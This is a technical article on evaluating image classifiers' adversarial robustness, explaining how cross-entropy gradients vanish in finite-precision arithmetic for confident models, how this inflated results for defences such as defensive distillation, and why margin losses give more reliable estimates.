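# Cross-entropy loss, gradient masking and margin losses in tests of adversarial robustness

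## How a classifier's robustness is measured by attacking it

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier assigns it to the wrong class. A classifier is robust to the extent that such alterations fail. Researchers can't compute robustness exactly for most neural networks, so they estimate it by attacking the classifier. They run an attack on each picture in a test set and measure the share of pictures the classifier still gets right, which is called the robust accuracy. The share it gets right without an attack is the clean accuracy.

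Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles figures for 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of models built to resist attack. Their average robust accuracy is 53.44% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that serves as the standard test. The most robust model reaches 75.28%, so it still misclassifies about a quarter of the pictures under attack. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best classifier with no defence.

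### The threat model

Those percentages hold for one particular kind of attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the description of the attacker a threat model and say it should cover the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The goal may be loose or strict. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class. As for capabilities, the usual rule caps the change to each colour value in the picture. If $x$ is the original picture and $x'$ the altered one, the attacker must keep

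$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $i$ runs over all the colour values. Mathematicians call the left-hand side the $\ell_\infty$ distance. An adversarial example is then any valid picture $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ that the classifier gets wrong.

On CIFAR-10 the usual $\varepsilon$ is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each value up or down by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and the attacker may change all of them at once. With 17 permitted settings for each value, the attacker can choose from up to roughly $10^{3780}$ pictures, so nobody tests robustness by trying them all.

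Finally, in a white-box attack the attacker may use the model's weights and gradients. Carlini and colleagues defend this with the principle from cryptography that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works, because designs do not stay secret. They admit that the cap on pixel changes matches real threats poorly, but argue for keeping it because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer restrictions too.

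### Logits, softmax and the cross-entropy loss

Before it names a class, a classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, with $z_y$ for the true class. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

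The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}.$$

A classifier might give three classes logits of 5, 3 and 0, where the first class is the true one. The softmax then gives the true class a probability of 0.876, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.13. If an attacker changes the picture so that the logits become 3.9, 4.1 and 0, the true class's probability drops to 0.446, the loss rises to 0.81, and the classifier predicts the second class.

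After training has adjusted the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, an attacker keeps them fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss. The attacker's actual goal is to make a different class score highest, but this is hard to optimise directly. The top class stays constant as the picture changes, then jumps at the boundary between two classes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't indicate which way the boundary lies. The attacker therefore needs a substitute that changes smoothly and tends to be high when the classifier is wrong. Cross-entropy meets both requirements, and anyone who has trained the network already has the code to differentiate it.

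Cross-entropy loss is an imperfect stand-in for misclassification. Suppose a ten-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and three other classes 0.20 each. The model is right, with a loss of 0.92. If it instead gives the true class 0.45 and one other class 0.55, it is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. With ten classes, a loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ guarantees a right answer and a loss above $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ guarantees a wrong one. Between those values, the answer can be right or wrong. An attack that keeps increasing the loss will eventually pass 2.30 if the permitted region contains such a point, so in practice the mismatch is often harmless and matters less than whether the attack can increase the loss.

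### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to climb is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from minimisation; here the attack goes uphill.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit it works like this:

1. Start at a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original picture.
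2. Run the picture through the network, compute the loss, and work backwards through the layers to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry in the gradient, and move each colour value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit, and keep every value within the valid range for a picture.
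5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $L$ for the loss,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right).$$

Because step 3 uses only the sign of each derivative, a colour value whose derivative is $10^{-20}$ moves exactly as far as one whose derivative is 10. A small gradient therefore does PGD no harm merely by being small. PGD is harmed when a derivative is exactly zero, because the colour value then stays where it is, or when a derivative is rounded so badly that its sign is wrong.

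Mądry and colleagues also used PGD in a defence called adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs so that it resists them. In each round, PGD searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed input.

They thought PGD was close to the best that any gradient-based attack could do, because they had restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few test pictures and the final losses were tightly bunched, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence for their own networks, where the loss visibly rose and then levelled off, but it does not carry over to every network. If the gradient vanishes, all the runs stay at a low loss, so their final losses are tightly bunched too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free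 Attacks*, later named PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two reasons why it can fail badly.

### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

A model is robust on a given picture if no adversarial example exists within $\varepsilon$ of it. An attack that finds one proves that the model is not robust on that picture. If the attack finds none, either none exists or the attack failed to find one that does. Measured robust accuracy counts both cases as successes for the model, so true robust accuracy can be lower than the measured figure but never higher.

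The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 87.3% of unmodified test pictures correctly. A single gradient step of full size reduced this to 56.1%, PGD with 7 steps to 50.0%, and PGD with 20 steps to 45.8%. The network was the same each time, so each stronger attack gave a tighter upper bound on its robust accuracy.

A weak attack can make a model look far more robust than it is. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) distinguish the true adversarial risk, the average loss under the worst permitted perturbation, from the surrogate risk, the average loss under the perturbation a particular attack finds. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack. A defence can get the same good score by lowering the true risk or by raising the obscurity. To see which had happened, they attacked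 several published defences with a method that estimates the slope from random trial changes instead of using the network's gradient. The accuracy of one defence for large photographs, which cleans up the picture before classifying it, fell from 75% to 0%. That of PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, fell from 75% to below 10%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues stayed close to its original 47%.

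Proofs can supply a lower bound on robustness that holds against any attack. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but the methods they describe mostly need a network designed for the purpose, and often certify far less robustness than the best unproven defences appear to have. Most models have only an attack-based figure, and its reliability depends on how strong the attack was.

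### Gradient masking

Many of the failures that inflate robustness figures are known as "gradient masking". Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the term for defences that leave the attacker without useful gradients. Their example was replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new picture the label of the most similar stored one and so has no gradient. They argued that such defences hide the directions in which the model is vulnerable without removing them. To show this, they trained a substitute network to imitate the target's outputs, built adversarial examples on the substitute, and tried them on the target. This worked against defensive distillation, a training method that had blocked the same attack when they aimed it directly at the defended network.

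The term has since widened. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) applies it to gradients that are too small, are too noisy or point in the wrong direction, whether or not the designer intended this. (CLEVER estimates how large a perturbation a model can withstand, and masking inflates this estimate just as it inflates robust accuracy.) In this wider sense, gradient masking is any property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

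Gradient masking can arise by accident. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, studied a training method that adds noise to protect the privacy of the people in the data. The method was not designed to defend against adversarial examples, but with some settings, PGD's success rate against one of their networks levelled off after about ten steps and never reached 100%. Earlier researchers had seen the same plateau and interpreted it as a gain in robustness.

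Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, sorted the ways in which a defence can spoil its gradients into three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. The defence may contain an operation with no usable derivative, or the arithmetic may be numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients depend on randomness at test time, so a gradient from one random draw misleads the attacker about the next.
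- Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to use. Athalye and colleagues trace them to defences that feed a network's output back in as input many times over, which amounts to a very deep computation.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" presents an attack technique for each type of obfuscated gradient and examines nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

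The cross-entropy loss causes trouble mainly through vanishing gradients, although it fits this scheme a little awkwardly. The gradient shrinks because the classifier is almost certain of its answer, not because the network is deep. This happens at the softmax, right next to the loss, and computer arithmetic can then reduce the gradient to zero. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identifies the two main causes as rounding and underflow, in which the computer replaces a number too small for its format with zero. Athalye and colleagues would class numerical instability as a form of shattered gradients. The classification matters less than the effect on PGD, which has no direction to follow when the gradient is zero.

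This can happen without any defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. They ran PGD with the cross-entropy loss on 1,000 bubble images that one of these networks classified correctly. The gradient at the first step was exactly zero for every image.

The resulting error can be large. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and co-authors (2020) at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Its clean accuracy is 93.52%. Its robust accuracy was 89.48% under a version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and 0.00% under the same algorithm with a margin loss, which works directly on the differences between logits. The margin attack used nine runs per picture and the cross-entropy attack used one, but on the network of Mądry and colleagues the same two attacks gave 44.28% and 44.75%,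 so the extra runs are unlikely to explain much of the gap. Pang and co-authors had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4%. The cross-entropy result alone would have placed the network 14 points above the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's list.

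## Why the cross-entropy gradient disappears for a confident classifier

PGD computed a gradient of exactly zero on all 1,000 ballot images. This happened because the cross-entropy gradient contains a factor that shrinks exponentially as the classifier grows more confident, and computers store small enough numbers as zero. In exact arithmetic, a softmax probability never reaches 0 or 1, so the gradient would be nonzero unless the network itself were flat at that point.

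### Size and direction

Differentiating the cross-entropy loss with respect to the picture $x$ gives, as Croce and Hein write it,

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i .$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so $1-p_y$ equals the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities. Sharing the true-class term out among the wrong classes gives $\sum_{i\ne y} p_i \nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$, and taking out the factor $1-p_y$ gives

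$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (1-p_y) \sum_{i \ne y} w_i\, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y), \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_y}.$$

The weights $w_i$ are positive and add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average. Each $\nabla_x(z_i - z_y)$ points in the direction that most quickly closes the gap between wrong class $i$ and the true class. Their weighted average sets the direction of the gradient, and $1-p_y$, the total probability on wrong classes, scales its size.

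The weights simplify further. Cancelling the softmax's denominator leaves

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j}},$$

which is a softmax over the wrong classes alone. The true class's logit has dropped out. If a classifier becomes far surer of its answer while the wrong classes' logits and all the slopes stay as they were, the direction doesn't change at all.

The size does change, and quickly. Call the wrong class with the largest logit the runner-up, and the true class's logit minus the runner-up's the logit margin, $m$. With $K$ classes,

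$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} \;\le\; 1-p_y \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{K-1+e^{m}} .$$

For ten classes and a margin of 10, $1-p_y$ is between 0.000045 and 0.00041. Each further unit of margin divides it by roughly 2.7.

PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic it would take the same step whether $1-p_y$ is 0.5 or $10^{-200}$. Attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change usually divide the gradient by its own length, which also cancels the factor $1-p_y$. Plain gradient ascent, which steps by a fixed multiple of the raw gradient, would move very slowly when this factor is tiny. Saturation is the state in which $p_y$ is so close to 1 that the gradient is zero or badly rounded. It therefore harms PGD only through finite precision.

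This is easy to check in a two-class model. With one wrong class there is one weight, equal to 1, and the cross-entropy gradient is $(1-p_y)\nabla_x(z_2 - z_y)$. The simplest margin loss, the Carlini-Wagner loss, is minus the logit margin $m$, and its gradient is $\nabla_x(z_2 - z_y)$. The signs of the two gradients agree everywhere. Both losses also rank pictures in the same order, because $\mathrm{CE} = \log(1+e^{-m})$, which rises whenever $m$ falls. Even an attack that uses the loss to set its step size would therefore take the same steps with either one. From the same starting point and with the same settings, both attacks should end on the same picture, apart from numerical error. The ballot classifiers are two-class models, since they only classify a bubble as filled or not.

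With three or more classes, the losses can also legitimately differ because cross-entropy averages over all the wrong classes, while the Carlini-Wagner loss uses only the highest-scoring one.

### Where single precision fails

Most networks run in single precision, a format with 24 significant binary digits and a separate exponent. Neighbouring numbers are about $10^{-7}$ apart near 1 but much closer together near zero, and the smallest positive number is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. The format can therefore store a number like $2\times10^{-9}$ on its own, but loses it when it is added to 1. The cross-entropy gradient contains some terms that are small numbers on their own and others that depend on a small difference from 1, and the two kinds become zero at very different margins.

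Code normally subtracts the largest logit from every logit before taking exponentials, so that no exponential exceeds 1. In *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019) computed the log-sum-exp term of the loss in half precision for 2,500 sets of logits, with values from about −19 to 20, from a network that classifies handwritten digits. Without the subtraction, the term overflowed to infinity for 475 of the sets. With it, the only remaining risk is underflow, which they call harmless because it affects only terms that are negligible beside 1. That is right for computing the loss, but an attacker on a confident classifier needs those terms because they are all that is left in the gradient.

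Libraries also merge the softmax and the logarithm into one operation. PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.log_softmax* does so because the two separate steps are slower and numerically unstable. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) gives the derivative of the merged operation, and applied to the cross-entropy loss it yields

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_y} = -1 + e^{\log p_y}, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_i} = e^{\log p_i} \quad (i \ne y).$$

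Each wrong-class entry is a bare exponential, which single precision can hold accurately even when it is tiny. The true-class entry is the difference of two numbers that are both almost 1. With one serious rival, it all goes wrong in this order as the margin grows:

- **Up to about 16.6.** All entries are present, but the true-class entry carries an absolute error of up to about $6\times10^{-8}$. At a margin of 10 that is 0.1% of its value, and at 15 it can be a fifth.
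- **From 16.6 to 87.3.** The runner-up's exponential is now below $2^{-24} \approx 6\times10^{-8}$, so adding it to 1 gives 1. The computed $p_y$ is exactly 1 and the true-class entry is exactly 0. The wrong-class entries are still accurate.
- **From 87.3 to 103.3.** The exponential is subnormal: it has fallen below the smallest number the format stores with full accuracy, and it loses binary digits as it shrinks further.
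- **Above 103.3.** The exponential underflows. Every entry is zero, PGD stays at its starting point, and the measured robust accuracy is just the accuracy on slightly noisy pictures.

A check for zero gradients will not catch the problem in the range from 16.6 to 87.3. Backpropagation there gives $\sum_{i\ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$, with the $-\nabla_x z_y$ part missing. The attack still raises the wrong classes' logits but ignores its effect on the true class's logit. The harm depends on the network. If a two-class network's logits always satisfy $z_2 = -z_y$, then $\nabla_x z_2$ is exactly half of $\nabla_x(z_2 - z_y)$, so every component has the correct sign. But if some change to the image raises all the logits equally, the incomplete gradient will steer the attack towards that change even though it doesn't affect the classifier's answer.

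Computing the loss more accurately doesn't fix this. Blanchard and colleagues recommend a library function that computes $\log(1+s)$ accurately for tiny $s$, which gives a loss of $2\times10^{-9}$ instead of 0 at a margin of 20. But when the derivative is computed from this loss, the exponential of $-2\times10^{-9}$ rounds to 1, and the subtraction gives 0 again. Computing the true-class entry as minus the sum of the wrong-class entries would avoid the problem up to a margin of 87, where the exponentials themselves degrade.

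*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) reports losses in this region for an ordinary, undefended CIFAR-10 network. Many of the images on which a one-step attack failed had a loss below $10^{-8}$, which corresponds to a margin above about 18.4. One of the paper's remedies was to aim the cross-entropy loss at the second most likely class. When $p_y$ is close to 1, the gradient of $\log p_t$ for a target class $t$ is nearly $\nabla_x (z_t - z_y)$, which restores the true-class term without a small factor shrinking the gradient. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$, this remedy raised the success rate by up to 11% for the one-step attack and 4.5% for PGD. Part of the gain may come from targeting a single class rather than from fixing the numerical problem, since the remedy does both.

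### The thresholds in other formats

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, give the margins at which the exponential underflows as 16.64 in half precision, 103.28 in single and 744.44 in double. These follow from the formats. The smallest positive number is the smallest normal exponent combined with the last fraction digit:

- half precision: $2^{-14} \times 2^{-10} = 2^{-24}$, and $24 \log 2 = 16.64$
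- single precision: $2^{-126} \times 2^{-23} = 2^{-149}$, and $149 \log 2 = 103.28$
- double precision: $2^{-1022} \times 2^{-52} = 2^{-1074}$, and $1074 \log 2 = 744.44$

A computer that rounds to the nearest representable number rounds a result up to the smallest positive value, rather than down to zero, if the result is more than half that value. This raises each threshold by about 0.7.

The true-class entry disappears much earlier in every format, at minus the logarithm of the unit roundoff. The unit roundoff is the largest relative error that a single rounding can cause. Both kinds of threshold in the table follow from the parameters that Blanchard and colleagues list.

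| Format | True-class entry rounds to 0 above | Exponential subnormal above | Exponential 0 above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (fp16) | 7.6 | 9.7 | 16.64 |
| Single (fp32) | 16.6 | 87.3 | 103.28 |
| Double (fp64) | 36.7 | 708 | 744.44 |
| bfloat16 | 5.5 | not supported | 87.3 |

Two different failures occur at a margin of 16.6. In half precision the whole gradient underflows, while in single precision only the true-class entry becomes zero. The thresholds agree because $2^{-24}$ is both the smallest positive half-precision number and the unit roundoff of single precision. The bfloat16 format keeps single precision's exponent range but has only 8 significant bits. It avoids underflow about as well as single precision does, but its true-class entry becomes zero at a margin of 5.5, which is not an extreme level of confidence.

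Three common details of an attack's code change the margin at which the gradient becomes zero. Subnormal arithmetic is slow on some hardware, and NVIDIA's *Floating-Point Computation* describes a compiler option, also switched on by the "fast math" setting, that replaces subnormal numbers with zero. The single-precision exponential then becomes zero at a margin of 87.3 instead of 103.3. Code that averages the loss over a batch of pictures also divides each picture's gradient by the batch size, so with 1,000 pictures the gradient underflows at a margin smaller by $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. An attack that divides by the gradient's Euclidean length must first square the gradient's entries. In single precision the square of anything below about $3\times10^{-23}$ is zero, so for slopes of ordinary size a naive implementation computes a length of zero at a margin of about 52.

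### A worked example with three classes

If a classifier assigns logits of 4, 2 and 1 to an input whose true class is the first, the margin is 2. Multiplying all three logits by a positive factor multiplies the margin by the same factor, but doesn't change the predicted class, since the order of the logits stays the same.

A single colour value in the picture is enough to show what happens to PGD's steps. If raising it changes the three original logits at rates of −3, −2 and −4.2, the gap between the true class and the second class closes at a rate of 1, while the gap between the true class and the third widens at a rate of 1.2. Lowering the value would instead close the gap with the third class at a rate of 1.2. Raising it is the quicker way to an error, because a gap of 2 closing at a rate of 1 disappears before a gap of 3 closing at a rate of 1.2.

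The gradient column below gives the derivatives with respect to the three scaled logits as single precision computes them.

| Factor | Probabilities | Weights on classes 2 and 3 | Single-precision gradient | Step, exact | Step, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.391, 0.320, 0.289 | 0.525, 0.475 | −0.609, 0.320, 0.289 | down | down |
| 1 | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.731, 0.269 | −0.156, 0.114, 0.042 | up | up |
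| 10 | $1 - 2.1\times10^{-9}$, $2.1\times10^{-9}$, $9.4\times10^{-14}$ | 0.99995, 0.00005 | 0, $2.1\times10^{-9}$, $9.4\times10^{-14}$ | up | down |
| 100 | $1 - 1.4\times10^{-87}$, $1.4\times10^{-87}$, $5.1\times10^{-131}$ | 1 to 43 decimal places, $3.7\times10^{-44}$ | 0, 0, 0 | up | none |

Even without numerical errors, the scale factor changes the direction of the cross-entropy gradient. At a factor of 0.1, the weights on the two wrong classes are almost equal, so the attack pushes towards both at once. In this example, that lowers the colour value, moving it towards the more distant class. As the factor rises, the weight shifts to the runner-up, and in the limit the cross-entropy gradient has the same direction as the gradient of the Carlini-Wagner loss.

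In single precision, however, a factor of 10 gives a margin of 20, and the true-class entry of the gradient with respect to the logits rounds to zero. The step then depends only on how the wrong classes' logits change. The second class's logit falls when the colour value rises, so PGD lowers the value, which is the opposite of the correct step. At a factor of 100, PGD leaves the value unchanged.

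Double precision wouldn't fix the last row. Its exponentials wouldn't underflow at a margin of 200, but the true-class entry is zero at any margin above about 36.7. The gradient would be 0, $1.4\times10^{-87}$ and $5.1\times10^{-131}$, so PGD would lower the colour value, which is a step in the wrong direction, instead of taking no step.

### Experiments at a fixed scale

Since the scale of the logits has no effect on the classifier's answers, a tester can choose it. Croce and Hein did this with a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and co-authors, dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and running 100 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy loss each time. With the original logits nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was useless. Dividing the logits was enough to give a far more accurate figure. (Yu and Xu found margins in the thousands on this model, well out of reach of double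 precision too.)

Yu and Xu studied the effect of scale more systematically. Before each gradient computation, they multiplied the logits by $c = T/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two largest logits, and treated $c$ as a constant when differentiating. This sets the margin to $T$ for every correctly classified image. The same rescaling later became an attack loss of its own.

They first measured the relative error of a single gradient on a two-class task in half precision. The error was smallest when $T$ was about 1. It grew slowly as $T$ moved away from 1 in either direction and jumped to 100% once $T$ passed the underflow threshold.

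They then ran full 100-step attacks, with $T$ fixed during each attack, on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. In half precision, the measured accuracy and the share of colour values the attack left unchanged both followed the same curve as the error, and the attack was strongest near $T = 1$. Above the threshold, the attack changed nothing, so the "robust" accuracy equalled the clean accuracy.

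Repeating the attacks in single and double precision gave curves of much the same shape, but the collapse came at a larger $T$. With ordinary PGD, which omits the rescaling, the measured robustness of this network was nearly the same in all three formats. Yu and Xu conclude that higher precision only delays the failure and takes considerably more computing time. That is fair for underflow, but the delay is sometimes all a tester needs. For example, a model with margins of 150 gives no gradient in single precision and a nonzero one in double.

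### Does rounding explain failures at moderate margins?

Yu and Xu also blame rounding for the loss of accuracy at small $T$, which is gentler than the collapse at large $T$. They tracked the margin on pictures where the ordinary cross-entropy attack failed and the rescaled one succeeded. With ordinary cross-entropy, the margin dropped close to zero within a few steps and then stayed just above it, while with rescaling it continued below zero. They believe the gradient's relative error grows as a picture nears the boundary between two classes, and that this holds the attack back.

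Yu later turned the idea into a theory. For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, it bounds the relative error of the gradient by

$$\frac{\epsilon_{\max}}{\left|\,c\,(1-p_y^{c})\,\nabla_x (z_{2} - z_y)\right|},$$

where $z_2$ is the runner-up's logit, $p_y^c$ is the true class's probability after scaling by $c$, and $\epsilon_{\max}$ is $2^{-10}$, $2^{-23}$ or $2^{-52}$ for half, single and double precision. The slope $\nabla_x(z_2 - z_y)$ doesn't depend on $c$, so the best scale is the one that makes $c\,(1-p_y^c)$ largest. Too large a $c$ drives $1-p_y^c$ towards zero, and too small a $c$ shrinks the product directly. With two classes the product is $\frac{1}{\Delta}\cdot\frac{T}{1+e^{T}}$, which peaks at $T \approx 1.28$, pleasingly close to the value Yu and Xu had found by experiment. With more classes the best $T$ depends on all the logits, so the method recomputes it at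 every step. The theory has separate results for attacks that have already succeeded and for targeted attacks.

Yu's bound is weak because it treats $\epsilon_{\max}$ as an absolute error, the same for every gradient however small. The value it uses, $2^{-23}$, is the spacing of single-precision numbers just above 1, and smaller numbers are more closely spaced. Blanchard and colleagues bound the relative error of each softmax probability by about $(n + 2 + 2R)u$, where $n$ is the number of classes, $R$ the gap between the largest and smallest logits, and $u$ the unit roundoff. For ten classes with logits spread over 30 units, that is about four parts in a million in single precision. Yu's bound allows a relative error of more than 5,000% at a margin of 20 and a slope of 1.

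An absolute error is the right model for the true-class entry, though, because that entry is computed by subtracting one number near 1 from another. Yu's bound passes 100% at a margin of about 16, almost exactly where the entry becomes zero. The bound therefore describes the true-class entry fairly well but the rest of the gradient poorly.

At small margins even this entry is accurate, and the bound, taken literally, implies almost no error. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and Xu tested, trained with a method called hypersphere embedding, has margins below 1. Its robust accuracy was 61.43% under PGD with ordinary cross-entropy and 53.85% with the rescaled loss. With a margin below 1, $1-p_y$ is at least 0.27, and Yu's bound for single precision is then below $5\times10^{-7}$ divided by the slope. Errors that small can flip the sign of a derivative only if it is already very close to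 zero, so they can hardly explain a difference of seven and a half percentage points.

Rescaling the logits can change the direction of the attack, even on a computer with unlimited precision. Yu illustrates the theory with ten logits, in which the second largest is 0.2 below the largest and the third is 1.3 below it. At the original scale, the runner-up class has 62% of the weight in the cross-entropy gradient. Choosing the scale that gives the smallest error bound multiplies the logits by about 6.4, which raises the runner-up's weight to 99.9%.

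The same effect would explain the attacks that stalled just short of the boundary. Near the boundary, $1-p_y$ is about a half or more, so the subtraction is at its most accurate. But several wrong classes may have similar logits, and the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy then combines the directions towards all of them, when moving towards the nearest one alone would cross the boundary.

Yu and Xu's comparison of number formats also suggests that rounding doesn't cause the weaker attacks at small $T$. Rounding errors are about half a billion times smaller in double precision than in single precision. If they were the cause, the small-$T$ side of the curve should have flattened out in double precision, but it kept its shape. Half precision may be a partial exception. Numbers below $6\times10^{-5}$ are subnormal in that format, and a small $c$ can push many entries of the gradient into that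 range. Also, the error curve measured on two classes can't come from spreading weight over rivals, because there is only one rival.

Choosing the scale $T$ more exactly also makes little difference. On 15 CIFAR-10 networks, recomputing the best $T$ at every step lowered the measured robust accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points compared with keeping $T$ at 1. If cross-entropy does worse than other losses in single precision at margins below about 10, the gradient's direction is therefore a more likely cause than numerical error.

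## Which models are likely to saturate

Whether a test reaches these thresholds depends on the size of the network's logits, which an evaluator can often guess from the training procedure before running any attack. Some defences deliberately inflate the logits or flatten the output, and ordinary training can have much the same effect unintentionally.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known example is now history. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, introduced defensive distillation, which adds a temperature $T$ to the softmax:

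$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for every training picture, at the same temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network.

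During training the loss depends on $z/T$, so the distilled network needs logits about $T$ times as large as an ordinary network's to reach the same probabilities. A network trained at $T = 100$ needs a margin of 500 to match an ordinary network's margin of 5. Step 4 then applies an ordinary softmax to these logits, and in single precision its exponentials underflow to zero when the margin exceeds about 103.

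Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, at most 112 per picture, to reach a chosen wrong class. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, distillation at $T = 100$ cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added a test with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one full-size step along the sign of the gradient. FGSM's success rate on MNIST fell from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

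Papernot and colleagues measured the average gradient at each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. It was below $10^{-40}$ for 8 pictures on the ordinary network and for 7,908 on the network distilled at $T = 100$. They concluded that the distilled network is smooth, with an output that barely changes around each picture, so an attacker would need a larger perturbation. But they computed in single precision, where anything below about $10^{-38}$ is subnormal or zero.

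Their mathematical argument has a gap at the same place. The slope of a probability is

$$\nabla_x p_i = \frac{p_i}{T} \sum_l p_l\, \nabla_x (z_i - z_l),$$

which shrinks as $T$ rises if the logits stay fixed. Training doesn't keep them fixed. It makes the logits and their slopes roughly $T$ times larger, which cancels the $1/T$, and step 4 then removes the $1/T$ altogether. What makes the gradient tiny at test time is the product of $p_i$ and $p_l$, since one of any two different probabilities is almost zero when the softmax saturates.

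Their own confidence figures show the saturation. They averaged the top probability over the CIFAR-10 test set, counting each misclassified picture as zero, and got 81.06% for a network distilled at $T = 20$. Its accuracy was 81.39%, so its average confidence on the pictures it classified correctly was about 99.6%.

### How Carlini and Wagner broke it

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of a picture's ten logits added up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$, an 83-fold increase. They then modified the attack to divide the logits by $T$ before the softmax and use a simpler rule for choosing pixels. On the distilled network, the modified attack reached its target class for 96.4% of pictures and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On the ordinary network, it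 succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They admit that this comparison is a little unfair because they tuned the modifications for the distilled network.

Their longer study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), traced the failure of cross-entropy attacks to single-precision arithmetic, which had rounded the gradient and most of the wrong classes' probabilities to zero. Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature $T$ fixed the problem, as did replacing cross-entropy with a difference of logits, a loss now named after them. With the new loss, their attacks succeeded on every image, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, under each of three measures of perturbation size. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between the temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example the attack found (a correlation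 of −0.05).

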